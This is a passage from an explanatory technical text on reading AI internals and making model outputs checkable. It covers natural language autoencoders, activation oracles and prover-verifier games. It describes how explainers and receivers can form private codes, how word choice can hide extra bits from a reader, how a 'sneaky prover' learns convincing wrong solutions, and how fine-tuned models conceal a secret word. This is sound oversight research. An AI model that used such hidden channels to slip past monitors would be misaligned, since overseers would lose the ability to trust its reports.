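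where *tₖ* is the *k*-th word of the correct description. They learned to interpret messages with a contrastive loss. One network turned observations into embeddings and another did the same for descriptions. The loss subtracted the cosine similarity of each matching pair and added that of each mismatched pair, so training brought matching pairs together and pushed the others apart. Both losses applied throughout training, alongside the game reward.

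These agents outperformed every comparison method in all five games, although their messages averaged only 1.2 words. Part of the benefit came from learning to describe observations, since agents that did this but never sent a message still did better than agents that did neither. This suggests that the descriptions helped them represent the game.

The researchers also tested agents with unfamiliar partners by forming teams of four from up to four separate training runs. The agents that wrote words lost a moderate amount of performance but remained the best in every mix. Agents trained with a version of LangGround's loss, one of the comparison methods, had all learned from the same descriptions, yet they lost about as much as agents whose messages had no grounding. This version used messages of four numbers instead of the original 256, so the result may not apply to the original method. Agents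 from different runs may also have learned different ways of playing, which would reduce performance even if they understood each other perfectly.

No person read the agents' messages in this study either, but the researchers did insert messages by hand to see how the agents responded. After receiving "Prey North", agents became more likely to move north. The effect of "Prey West" was less clear because these agents already tended to move west.

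Both language methods need suitable descriptions for a large share of situations. Supplying them is easy on a grid, where a rule can look up the prey's position, but not for a language model's activations.

### Naming the features of a vision model

An engineer can also use a shared embedding space to describe a model that never learned to send messages. The best-known such space is CLIP's, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained on photographs and their captions with a contrastive loss similar to the one above. As a result, a picture of a zebra has an embedding close to that of the word "zebra".

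Suppose the engineer wants to know what one internal feature of a different vision model responds to. She runs a set of images through the model and records how strongly the feature responds to each. She then uses CLIP to compute the similarity between each image and each word on a list, and chooses the word whose similarities to the images correlate best with the feature's responses. The numbers below are invented.

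| Image | Feature's response | Similarity to "stripes" | Similarity to "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Striped shirt | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Horse | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Cup | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The responses have a correlation of 0.99 with "stripes" and 0.71 with "zebra", so she would call the feature "stripes". If she left out the shirt, the correlation with "zebra" would rise to 0.95, and she would have little reason to prefer one name over the other. The quality of a name therefore depends on whether the images distinguish between the candidate words. It also depends on the list of words, because the procedure returns the best match even when no word fits.

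This method leaves the vision model unchanged, so it doesn't affect the model's performance or give it an opportunity to develop a private code. But a feature's name may be wrong or cover only part of what the feature does. A sensible check is to test whether someone who knows only the name can predict which new images will activate the feature.

### What the nearest word leaves out

When training does shape the message, a correct reading can still be incomplete. In the earlier online shop example, "refuse" might have the embedding (1, 0, 0) and "approve" (0, 1, 0). The explainer has to report that the target model is about to refuse a request, but the receiver earns more if it also gets the reason for the refusal.

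| Reason for refusing | Message | Similarity to "refuse" | Similarity to "approve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | (1, 0, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Out of stock | (1, 0, −0.3) | 0.96 | 0 |

A person who looks up the nearest word reads "refuse" in both cases, which is true. The receiver can look at the sign of the third number and learn the reason as well. Researchers call this leakage, because information gets through the channel without appearing in the reading. (Label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer to be predicted, is a different problem.)

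An alignment loss like LangGround's discourages leakage but can't rule it out. The loss for each message here is 1 − 0.96, or about 0.04. When the third number, ε, is small, the loss is approximately ε²/2, so using 0.03 instead of 0.3 reduces it roughly a hundredfold, to 0.0004. The receiver can still read the sign, and the benefit of knowing the reason stays the same. Noise in the channel would set a lower limit on ε, because the receiver couldn't detect very small differences. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the explainer could send (1, 0, 0) for fraud and (2, 0, 0) for stock with no loss.

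Real messages leave much more room than this example. At a similarity of 0.8, about the level LangGround reached, the part of the message at right angles to the sentence's embedding is 0.6 times as long as the whole message vector. That part may be mostly noise, but receivers can respond to differences that no word describes. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) trained agents to use a small set of fixed vectors to guide each other to a location. When the researchers replaced a message with a blend of two vectors, the receiving agent often went to a point between the two corresponding places, although it had never received a blend in training.

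One could measure leakage by replacing each message with the embedding of its translation and checking how much the team's performance falls. LangGround comes close to this test, because its agents sent each other full vectors but GPT-4 received only the translated sentences. Teams with a GPT-4 partner needed 8.5 steps in the easier search game, while teams of only LangGround agents needed 4.3. But GPT-4 also played the game differently, so it isn't clear how much of the gap came from information lost in translation.

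The same problem affects concept-based models, which are meant to be understandable because they make decisions in two stages. The first network scores an input on concepts that people have named, and the second uses only those scores to reach a decision. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red breast" and "long beak". The first network might give "red breast" a score of 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for another. A person would read both as "yes", but the second network can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. If the person corrects 0.75 to 1, the decision may change to the wrong species, even though the bird does have a red breast.

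### Sending only the word

The direct remedy is to remove everything from the message except the word. A concept-based model can do this by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second network receives it. A system that sends embeddings can replace the message with the embedding of the nearest word.

The replacement has to happen during training. If it happens only when a person reads the message, the receiver still gets the full vector and the reading remains incomplete. However, choosing the nearest word is an abrupt step, and ordinary training needs to know how a small change in the network would affect the result. Tucker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the speaker choose one row from a table *T*,

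message = *d* × *T*,

where *d* is a list with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. The receiver gets exactly one row of *T*, so there is no remainder to hide information in. When the training procedure calculates how to adjust the speaker, it replaces the abrupt choice with a smooth approximation. The rows can be learned, or an engineer can set them to the embeddings of real words and keep them fixed.

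Tucker and colleagues used fixed rows in a game in which a listener had to pick one of two images based on a speaker's message, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The images came from ten classes, such as animals and vehicles, two of which were left out of training. The researchers also gave the speaker 100 examples of images with the correct word and penalised the squared difference between its message and that word's embedding. They then gave the listeners messages from different sources, including captions by people who had not trained with them.

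| Source of the message | Fixed words, familiar classes | Fixed words, new classes | Free vectors, familiar classes | Free vectors, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained speaker | 93% | 66% | 91% | 68% |
| The name of the class | 93% | 58% | 91% | 55% |
| Captions written by people | 70% | 56% | 73% | 53% |

Restricting messages to fixed words barely hurt performance in this game, but it also didn't make the listeners much better at understanding people. With either kind of message, accuracy fell by about 20 points when people wrote the captions, and for new classes it was only slightly above chance. Fixed words prevent leakage, but training a listener on ten of them does little to prepare it for anything else people might write.

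A second experiment tested whether people could understand the agents. The rows of *T* were learned and had no connection with English. Participants saw a map of the agents' messages with eight labelled, and had to decide which of two images an unlabelled message referred to. They were right 70% of the time. But one image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, and the reward had penalised confusion between these groups most heavily. Participants could therefore have succeeded just by noticing which group the unlabelled point was closer to. In a follow-up study with human and AI teammates, *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), people learned messages of this type faster and better than arbitrary symbols.

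Restricting messages to words hurts performance more when the information doesn't fit into them. In Tucker and colleagues' location game, where the target could be anywhere, agents that could send any vector earned an average reward of −98, compared with −114 for those limited to a fixed set (closer to zero is better). A choice among the 1,893 messages that Li and colleagues recorded for one version of the search game carries at most 11 bits, while a vector of 256 numbers stored at the usual precision can hold 8,192. More recently, Du, Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the loss in performance in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* by combining compressed autoencoder symbols with alignment to text from a language model. They report gains in performance, efficiency and interpretability.

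Even a message made only of words can carry more than its plain meaning. If the list contains both "refuse" and "decline", the explainer can use the first for suspected fraud and the second for items out of stock. Both words are true in both cases, and an outside reader would see no difference. One such choice conveys one bit, so a paragraph with twenty of them could distinguish about a million hidden messages.

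## Training a natural language autoencoder, step by step

A natural language autoencoder applies the explainer-and-receiver design to the activations of a large language model. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, the input is an activation and the code is a few short paragraphs of English. The explainer and the receiver are trained together, and the main reward is the receiver's success, so the relabelling argument applies. Whether the text stays readable depends on several training choices.

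### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account, describes the method as a round trip through three copies of one model. The first copy is the target model, which stays frozen. The second becomes the explainer and the third the receiver. One trip works as follows:

1. The target model processes a passage, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one position and one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the model. They rescale *h* to a length of 1.
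2. They insert *h* into a fixed prompt that asks the explainer to describe the content of a vector in four or five snippets.
3. The explainer writes a text *z*.
4. The receiver gets *z* inside a second fixed prompt and turns it into a reconstruction, *R(z)*.

The second step can insert an activation into the prompt because a language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers with as many entries as an activation. The explainer's prompt contains one placeholder token, and the researchers replace its list with the activation. They also multiply the activation by a large constant, so its magnitude is much larger than that of a normal token's list. They suspect that this helps it pass through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. A magnitude near the 75th percentile of the target model's activations at the layer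 the activation came from worked reasonably well for several open models.

The receiver keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. As Šekrst and Geld explain, its activation after reading the explanation lies in a different region from the target model's activation while reading the original passage. A learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds another vector, moves the receiver's activation into the target model's region to produce the answer.

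Training tries to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction,

*L* = average of |*h* − *R(z)*|².

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing *h̄* gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Suppose there are four activations of two numbers each, with an average of (0.6, 0.6).

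| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Mean of the column | | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.06/0.28, or about 0.79. This would be a good score for a real autoencoder, but in the two middle rows the reconstruction is no closer to the original than the average is. A high FVE can also hide an important omission. If a model's suspicion that it is in a test accounts for 1% of the variation in its activations, leaving the suspicion out of every explanation lowers the FVE by only about 0.01.

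### Two updates in each training step

In each training step, the explainer writes several explanations for every activation in a batch, and both models learn from them. The receiver's update is ordinary supervised learning, with an explanation as the input and the true activation as the target.

The explainer needs reinforcement learning because choosing words is an abrupt step, so ordinary training can't trace the error back to its weights. Its basic reward for a text is the negative squared error, −|*h* − *R(z)*|². For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which compares each explanation with the others for the same activation:

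score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes explanations with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four explanations have squared errors of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, their scores are about −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. The scores would be the same if the errors were ten times closer together. An explanation can therefore get a large positive score because of a phrase that barely helps the receiver, if the explanations are otherwise equally good.

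The two updates run in parallel, and within a step the explainer's update treats the receiver as fixed. Over many steps, however, the receiver adapts to whatever the explainer writes, so the two can develop a private code. Training gives them many opportunities to do so. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for 500 steps with 256 activations per step and eight explanations per activation, or about a million explanations in total.

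### The choices that affect readability

An unmodified copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, so it responds with nonsense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the warm start in early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled. FVE still increased, evidently because the receiver was learning to decode the garbled text.

They therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise each passage by listing the four or five features it judged most important for predicting the next words. The last feature had to describe the very end of the passage. They told Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where the passage stops. For example, one passage broke off partway through the name of a Korean royal chronicle. Claude wrote that the name needed completing and that the historical narrative was moving on to a cabinet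 meeting the following day. They then trained the explainer to produce these summaries from activations, and the receiver to produce activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before any reinforcement learning.

These summaries are guesses, because Claude saw the passage but not the activation. The explainer learns a style and a set of topics from them, and largely keeps both, but it can't learn from them what the activation contains. A poor warm start may also not show up in the reward. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), an autoencoder that started from implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as autoencoders with a normal warm start.

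The KL penalty compares the explainer with a copy of itself from just after the warm start, and that copy also receives the activation. The penalty can be weak. Bazzani and Mossing used a coefficient of 0.01, while typical differences between scores within a group are around 1, so the penalty probably slows drift more than it prevents it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no collapse into a hidden code after adding the warm start, but they expect that enough training would eventually cause this collapse.

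They also took the logarithm of the squared error before using it as the explainer's reward. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, occasionally produces activations far longer than usual. These had caused a few enormous errors, which the logarithm was meant to compress. Once the researchers rescaled every activation to the same length, the logarithm was no longer needed for this purpose. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training and slightly lowered one group of test results, but substantially improved writing quality and coherence at the same FVE. It isn't clear why. In the example with four explanations, using the logarithm changes the best score only from 1.4 to 1.5. Still, leaving it out is easy to try, and Bazzani and Mossing's recipe omits it.

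### Limits and charges for length

A length limit is supposed to stop the explainer from copying out the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept explanations under 500 tokens and took activations from longer passages, so the explainer couldn't copy a whole passage. Their explainers sometimes quoted whole sentences, but quotations didn't dominate the explanations.

However, copying even part of a passage can help the receiver a lot. Bazzani and Mossing trained a receiver on only the last 12 tokens of each passage, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They were investigating a variant in which the explainer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. The variant's explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version, and its FVE was about 0.8. The 150-token limit left plenty of room for these quotations. The variant did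 no worse on most of their other tests, so copying hadn't displaced the useful content.

Another option is to penalize each token. In experiments on Qwen3-8B, an independent researcher subtracted λ × (number of tokens) from the reward and trained each explainer for 250 steps.

| λ | Length compared with no charge | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | about 40% shorter | −0.015 |
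| 0.03 | usually a few words, occasionally none | below the warm start |

The receiver had accidentally stayed frozen in these runs, but repeating two of them with a receiver that trained normally gave similar results. A substantial part of a standard explanation therefore seems to contribute little to reconstruction. The explanations became shorter partly through terser wording, and nobody has measured how much of the reduction came from dropping unnecessary claims.

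With the highest length penalty, the explainer mostly repeated the last few words of the passage, or only the final token, which is text an auditor already has. A small penalty looks worthwhile because it saves reading time and barely lowers FVE, but a severe one favours the kind of copying that a length limit is meant to prevent. Penalising length could also encourage compressed wording that only the receiver can decode, which these experiments didn't test.

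### What the training achieves

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The model card for Anthropic's released Qwen2.5-7B explainer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 on the training distribution. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps for a larger open model. Comparing these figures requires care because FVE depends on how the baseline is defined. According to the notes to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, another independent model, a different definition would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points.

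FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training time added about the same amount, while writing quality declined steadily. Later training is therefore a poor tradeoff for readability, because each further gain in FVE takes longer and the text keeps getting worse in the meantime. An engineer should probably save checkpoints throughout the run and choose one by reading the explanations, rather than taking the one with the highest FVE.

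Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found the same decline when they repeated the recipe on three open models. A language model that saw only the explanations counted defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition. Over training, the count rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation. One passage was about a singer whose real surname was Grizzell, and its explanation gave him three different surnames, Ellis, Gellell and Ellzell. This is bad writing, but all three share letters with the real name, so together they may have helped the receiver more than a single guess.

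An explainer is also limited to describing one layer at one position. Bazzani and Mossing tried giving it activations from 28 layers while the receiver still rebuilt only one. It got better at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected at an early layer, and did about as well as the standard version or better on the other tests. But they point out that the reward still covers only the layer being rebuilt, so the explainer may omit useful information from elsewhere if it doesn't help rebuild that layer.

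### A reward for ruling out possibilities

Lek and colleagues also identified a gap in the reward itself. If *h* and the receiver's guess *u* both have length 1, the squared error is

|*h* − *u*|² = 2 − 2(*h* · *u*).

A text is usually compatible with many activations. If *μ* is their average, the expected error is 2 − 2(*μ* · *u*), which is smallest when *u* points in the same direction as *μ*. The lowest possible error is therefore 2 − 2|*μ*|, so the compatible activations affect the best achievable reward only through their average.

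Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, and the lowest possible error is 2. An explanation that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero. The error is still 2, so the explainer gets no extra reward for a true and informative statement.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the text and a noisy copy of the activation to the receiver, which must remove the noise. If the true direction is east and the noisy copy lies halfway between east and north, an explanation that rules out north now helps. The explainer's reward is the negative of the receiver's total error across many noise levels. The explainer's warm start and the KL penalty stay the same.

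The table shows the number of writing defects per explanation.

| Target model | Anthropic's released version | Standard recipe, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.45 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.78 | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Unsupported claims also became less common. The explanations remained about as informative, since a language model that read them could classify the original passages with an accuracy within one percentage point of what it achieved using explanations from the standard recipe. When the same language model had to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, its score rose by about two points for Gemma but fell by two for Qwen and four for Apertus.

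The result is promising, but the theory doesn't explain why the writing improved. The new reward still doesn't require sentences to be clear or true. Lek and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in other ways, so it's hard to attribute the whole effect to the reward. All the scores also come from a single judge model.

### What it costs

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 24 GPU-days (1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each), not counting the warm start. Using the explainer also takes a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens per activation. Explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts.

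Explaining several positions at once reduces the number of explanations needed. Bazzani and Mossing trained an explainer on single activations and on averages of up to 256 neighbouring ones. With averages of 16, the same transcript would need 625 explanations instead of 10,000. Whether averaging loses information depends on how widely the information is spread. When Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, signs of this were present throughout the made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging window grew longer than the passage. A secret word that the model had learned to conceal showed up mainly at the start of its reply, and averaging diluted it.

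Developers may also be able to reuse an explainer after training the target model further. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that explainers lost little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of the target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers applied existing explainers, without retraining them, to twelve models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions.

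### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev (2026) independently developed much the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He trained an explainer and a receiver for the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, starting with a warm start on about 50,000 examples, followed by 4,000 steps of GRPO. Explanations could be up to 128 tokens long, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations.

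Two differences affect readability. His warm start trained the explainer to answer questions about activations and predict nearby tokens, so it had no examples of full descriptions to imitate. His KL penalty penalized divergence from the original language model, which had no access to the activation, so the penalty protected fluency but not content.

The cosine similarity reached about 0.8, which isn't comparable to an FVE of 0.8. In the example with four activations, always guessing the average gives a cosine similarity of 0.85 but an FVE of 0. A more informative test checked whether a rebuilt activation was closer to its original than to 999 others, and it was in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this result mainly as confirmation that the round trip worked, while *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites it as the earliest evidence that an explanation can identify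 an activation without describing it.

The explanations often kept a passage's structure but changed its details. For a word problem in which Alice gave apples to Bob, the explainer wrote about Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had GPT-5 answer yes-or-no questions from the explanations and compared the results with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to answer one question.

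| Question | Linear probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the news item about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is the text in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The explainer had trained only on English text, and adding other languages raised the last figure to 78.5%. In another test, the activation came from just before the answer to a simple multiplication. When the answer had two digits, the explanation never contained the exact number, although a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time. An auditor who knows her question in advance and has labelled examples should therefore probably train a probe.

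### Readers that answer set questions

Supervised activation readers are intermediate between probes and autoencoders. They answer questions in ordinary language, such as "What language is this text in?", and learn from examples with known answers. Researchers often create these examples by giving the target model an instruction. If they tell the model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, they know something about its activations later in the conversation and can write matching questions and answers. The reader receives an activation and a question, and training raises the probability it gives to the correct answer.

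This set-up has no receiver, so training does not reward the reader for developing a private code. Its answers stay readable because it learns to imitate readable answers. However, researchers need to know what an activation contains before they can label it. This restricts the training data, and the reader has to generalise to everything else. It can sometimes do so. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, which describes readers of this kind, reports that they can uncover secret knowledge that a model learned through fine-tuning.

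Adding easier tasks helps, and some need no human labels. One is to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared this task with autoencoder training as preparation for question answering. Both worked better than no preparation, but the token task was often competitive with autoencoder training and needed less computing power. They conclude that an autoencoder isn't currently the most practical starting point for a question-answering reader. However, after two or three million examples on the token task, some readers ignored a question about hints and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

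That habit can also make a reader look better than it is. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text that the reader had recovered from the activation. The reader's answers were often too vague to check, and when the researchers pushed for specifics, it confidently made them up. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on questions that a reader can answer, but not by recovering the text.

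The wording of a question also matters. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rephrasing changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a reader could give a plausible yes without relying on the activation. The same statement is stronger evidence in an autoencoder's explanation, because nobody has mentioned Russian. Such a statement appeared when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly replied in Russian to an English message, and it is hard to see what question would have led an auditor to the same observation.

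## Training explanations that a weaker reader can check

The receiver in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the target model, so it may be able to use text that is too compressed or garbled for a person to understand. Developers can instead train the explainer with a less capable reader and reward only text that this reader can follow. The explainer then has to write out steps that a stronger reader could fill in, which may also make the text easier for people to follow.

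Most of the evidence comes from maths problems, where a program can check the answers and the explanation is a worked solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. A legible solution can still be unfaithful, meaning that the model found the answer in some other way.

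In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a GPT-4-family model only to get correct answers to grade-school problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Eventually they became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

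### The prover–verifier game

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues used a game with three roles:

- The helpful prover writes solutions and earns reward when they are correct and convincing.
- The sneaky prover earns reward when its solutions are wrong and convincing. It is the same model as the helpful prover, with a different prompt.
- The verifier is a much smaller model that reads a problem and a solution and gives a score for how likely the solution is to be correct.

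The sneaky prover makes it harder for the other two to develop a private code. Suppose the verifier learned to treat an opening "Certainly" as a sign that a solution is correct. The sneaky prover would earn more reward by starting its wrong solutions the same way. The verifier would then have to stop relying on the word, and in the long run it can use only signs of correctness that are hard to fake.

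One round of training works as follows:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score the correct solutions above the wrong ones.
3. The verifier stays fixed while the prover, also starting from its original weights, trains by reinforcement learning. Its prompt assigns it one of the two roles at random.
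4. Solutions from the new prover join the collection for the next round.

Only the collection of solutions carries over between rounds. The prover and the verifier also train on different problems. If *V* is the verifier's score, its training maximises the average of

log σ( *V*(correct solution) − *V*(wrong solution) ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A small additional term keeps the scores centred on zero.

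To calculate the prover's reward for a solution, the researchers subtract the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role from that solution's score. If the result is positive, the prover earns that amount when the solution fits its role and loses it otherwise. If the result is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either role. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
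|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Wrong, with a hidden error | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious error | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier can't follow therefore gives the helpful prover a lower reward than a wrong one that mildly convinces the verifier. The theory behind the game calls for the opposite order, but when Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, the verifier didn't consistently become harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers had developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell which one wrote a solution without checking the maths. A very small classifier could still tell the provers apart in later rounds with this reward, whereas with the reward in the table, the classifier's performance had dropped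 to about chance by the last round.

### The test with human judges

The researchers used problems from a standard collection of grade-school maths and added 100,000 synthetic ones. In the main experiment, pretraining (the initial training on text) used about a thousandth as much computation for the verifier as for the prover.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. One of its early solutions, to a problem about selling lemonade, discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". By round 3, it was working through a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of paint. It correctly calculated an area of 1,150 square feet, but then divided by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. In its solution, the flatmates therefore bought four gallons instead of three and paid $100 each instead of $75.

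In the human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers collected nearly 16,000 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. This is good evidence that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least for easy maths under time pressure.

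The evidence that the sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The method also needs problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which solutions are wrong. An engineer applying it to explanations of activations would need claims she can check independently, such as claims about a fact she trained into the target model.

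### How much weaker the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training with similar dynamics throughout the range |
| Equal | Accurate provers but poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

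A verifier that is too small may be unable to check a solution. Its score then has to depend on superficial features, and the prover learns to produce those. With the smallest verifier, the prover wrote one solution that repeated that it would introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts" and gave someone's father's age as 385.

The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier of equal ability, because the two models are similar. Another likely reason is that such a verifier can often solve the problem itself and compare the final answers, so it has little need for the steps and the prover gains little by making them clear.

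The researchers caution that both failures could be due to poor training settings, since they tuned the mix of earlier solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute. In addition, the human judgements for the equal verifier came from the flawed pilot. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact ratios probably depend on the task.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy in exchange for checkable text the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points in this experiment, where the helpful prover reached 60% accuracy and the other model 80%. OpenAI describes the same result by saying that the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone.

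Among current reasoning models, too, the more accurate ones tend to write reasoning that helps weaker models less, though the pattern is far from uniform. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 open models. They gave two small models gradually longer portions of each text and had them finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning was the second least helpful to the small models. Across all 12, accuracy and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.39. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, and its reasoning was the most helpful.

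More helpful reasoning also tended to be longer (correlation 0.68). A small model may benefit from thousands of words that would exhaust a person. The study didn't include human readers, so it can't show where they differ from small models.

Training for a weaker reader can even improve accuracy. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a smaller, frozen model continue from there. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was

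0.1 × (own answer correct) + 1.0 × (smaller model's answer correct),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on a set of competition-style problems to 77.0%, compared with 76.2% from training for correctness alone. For a Llama model with 8 billion, accuracy was 45.0% compared with 50.0%, a tax of five points. However, a model could also earn this reward by stating the answer early in its reasoning, which would help the smaller model without making the steps any clearer.

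### A separate translator

One possible cause of the tax is that the model works out its answer in the same text that the verifier uses to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the first one's rough reasoning into a clear proof. In February 2026, Kim and Lee formulated this suggestion as a game.

A solver is first trained for correctness alone and then frozen. A faithful translator receives the problem and the solver's text, and has to write a convincing solution with the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the same input plus the correct answer, and has to write a convincing solution with a different answer. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, as before.

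Kim and Lee analyse a version of the game in which the verifier commits to a scoring rule first and the translators then respond as well as they can. They prove that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy, exactly when three conditions hold:

- The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier fully accepts the faithful translator's solution whenever its answer is correct.
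- The verifier fully rejects every possible solution with a wrong answer.

The theorem doesn't ensure that a solution contains any steps, because all three conditions concern only final answers. Suppose the verifier already knows the answer to every problem and accepts a solution whenever its last line is right. A translator that writes only "Answer: 168" then meets all three conditions. Training will push the translator to include steps only if the verifier can't solve the problems without help. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

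In the experiment, the solver and translators were Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Training used 16,000 grade-school problems and lasted eight rounds. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Helpful prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

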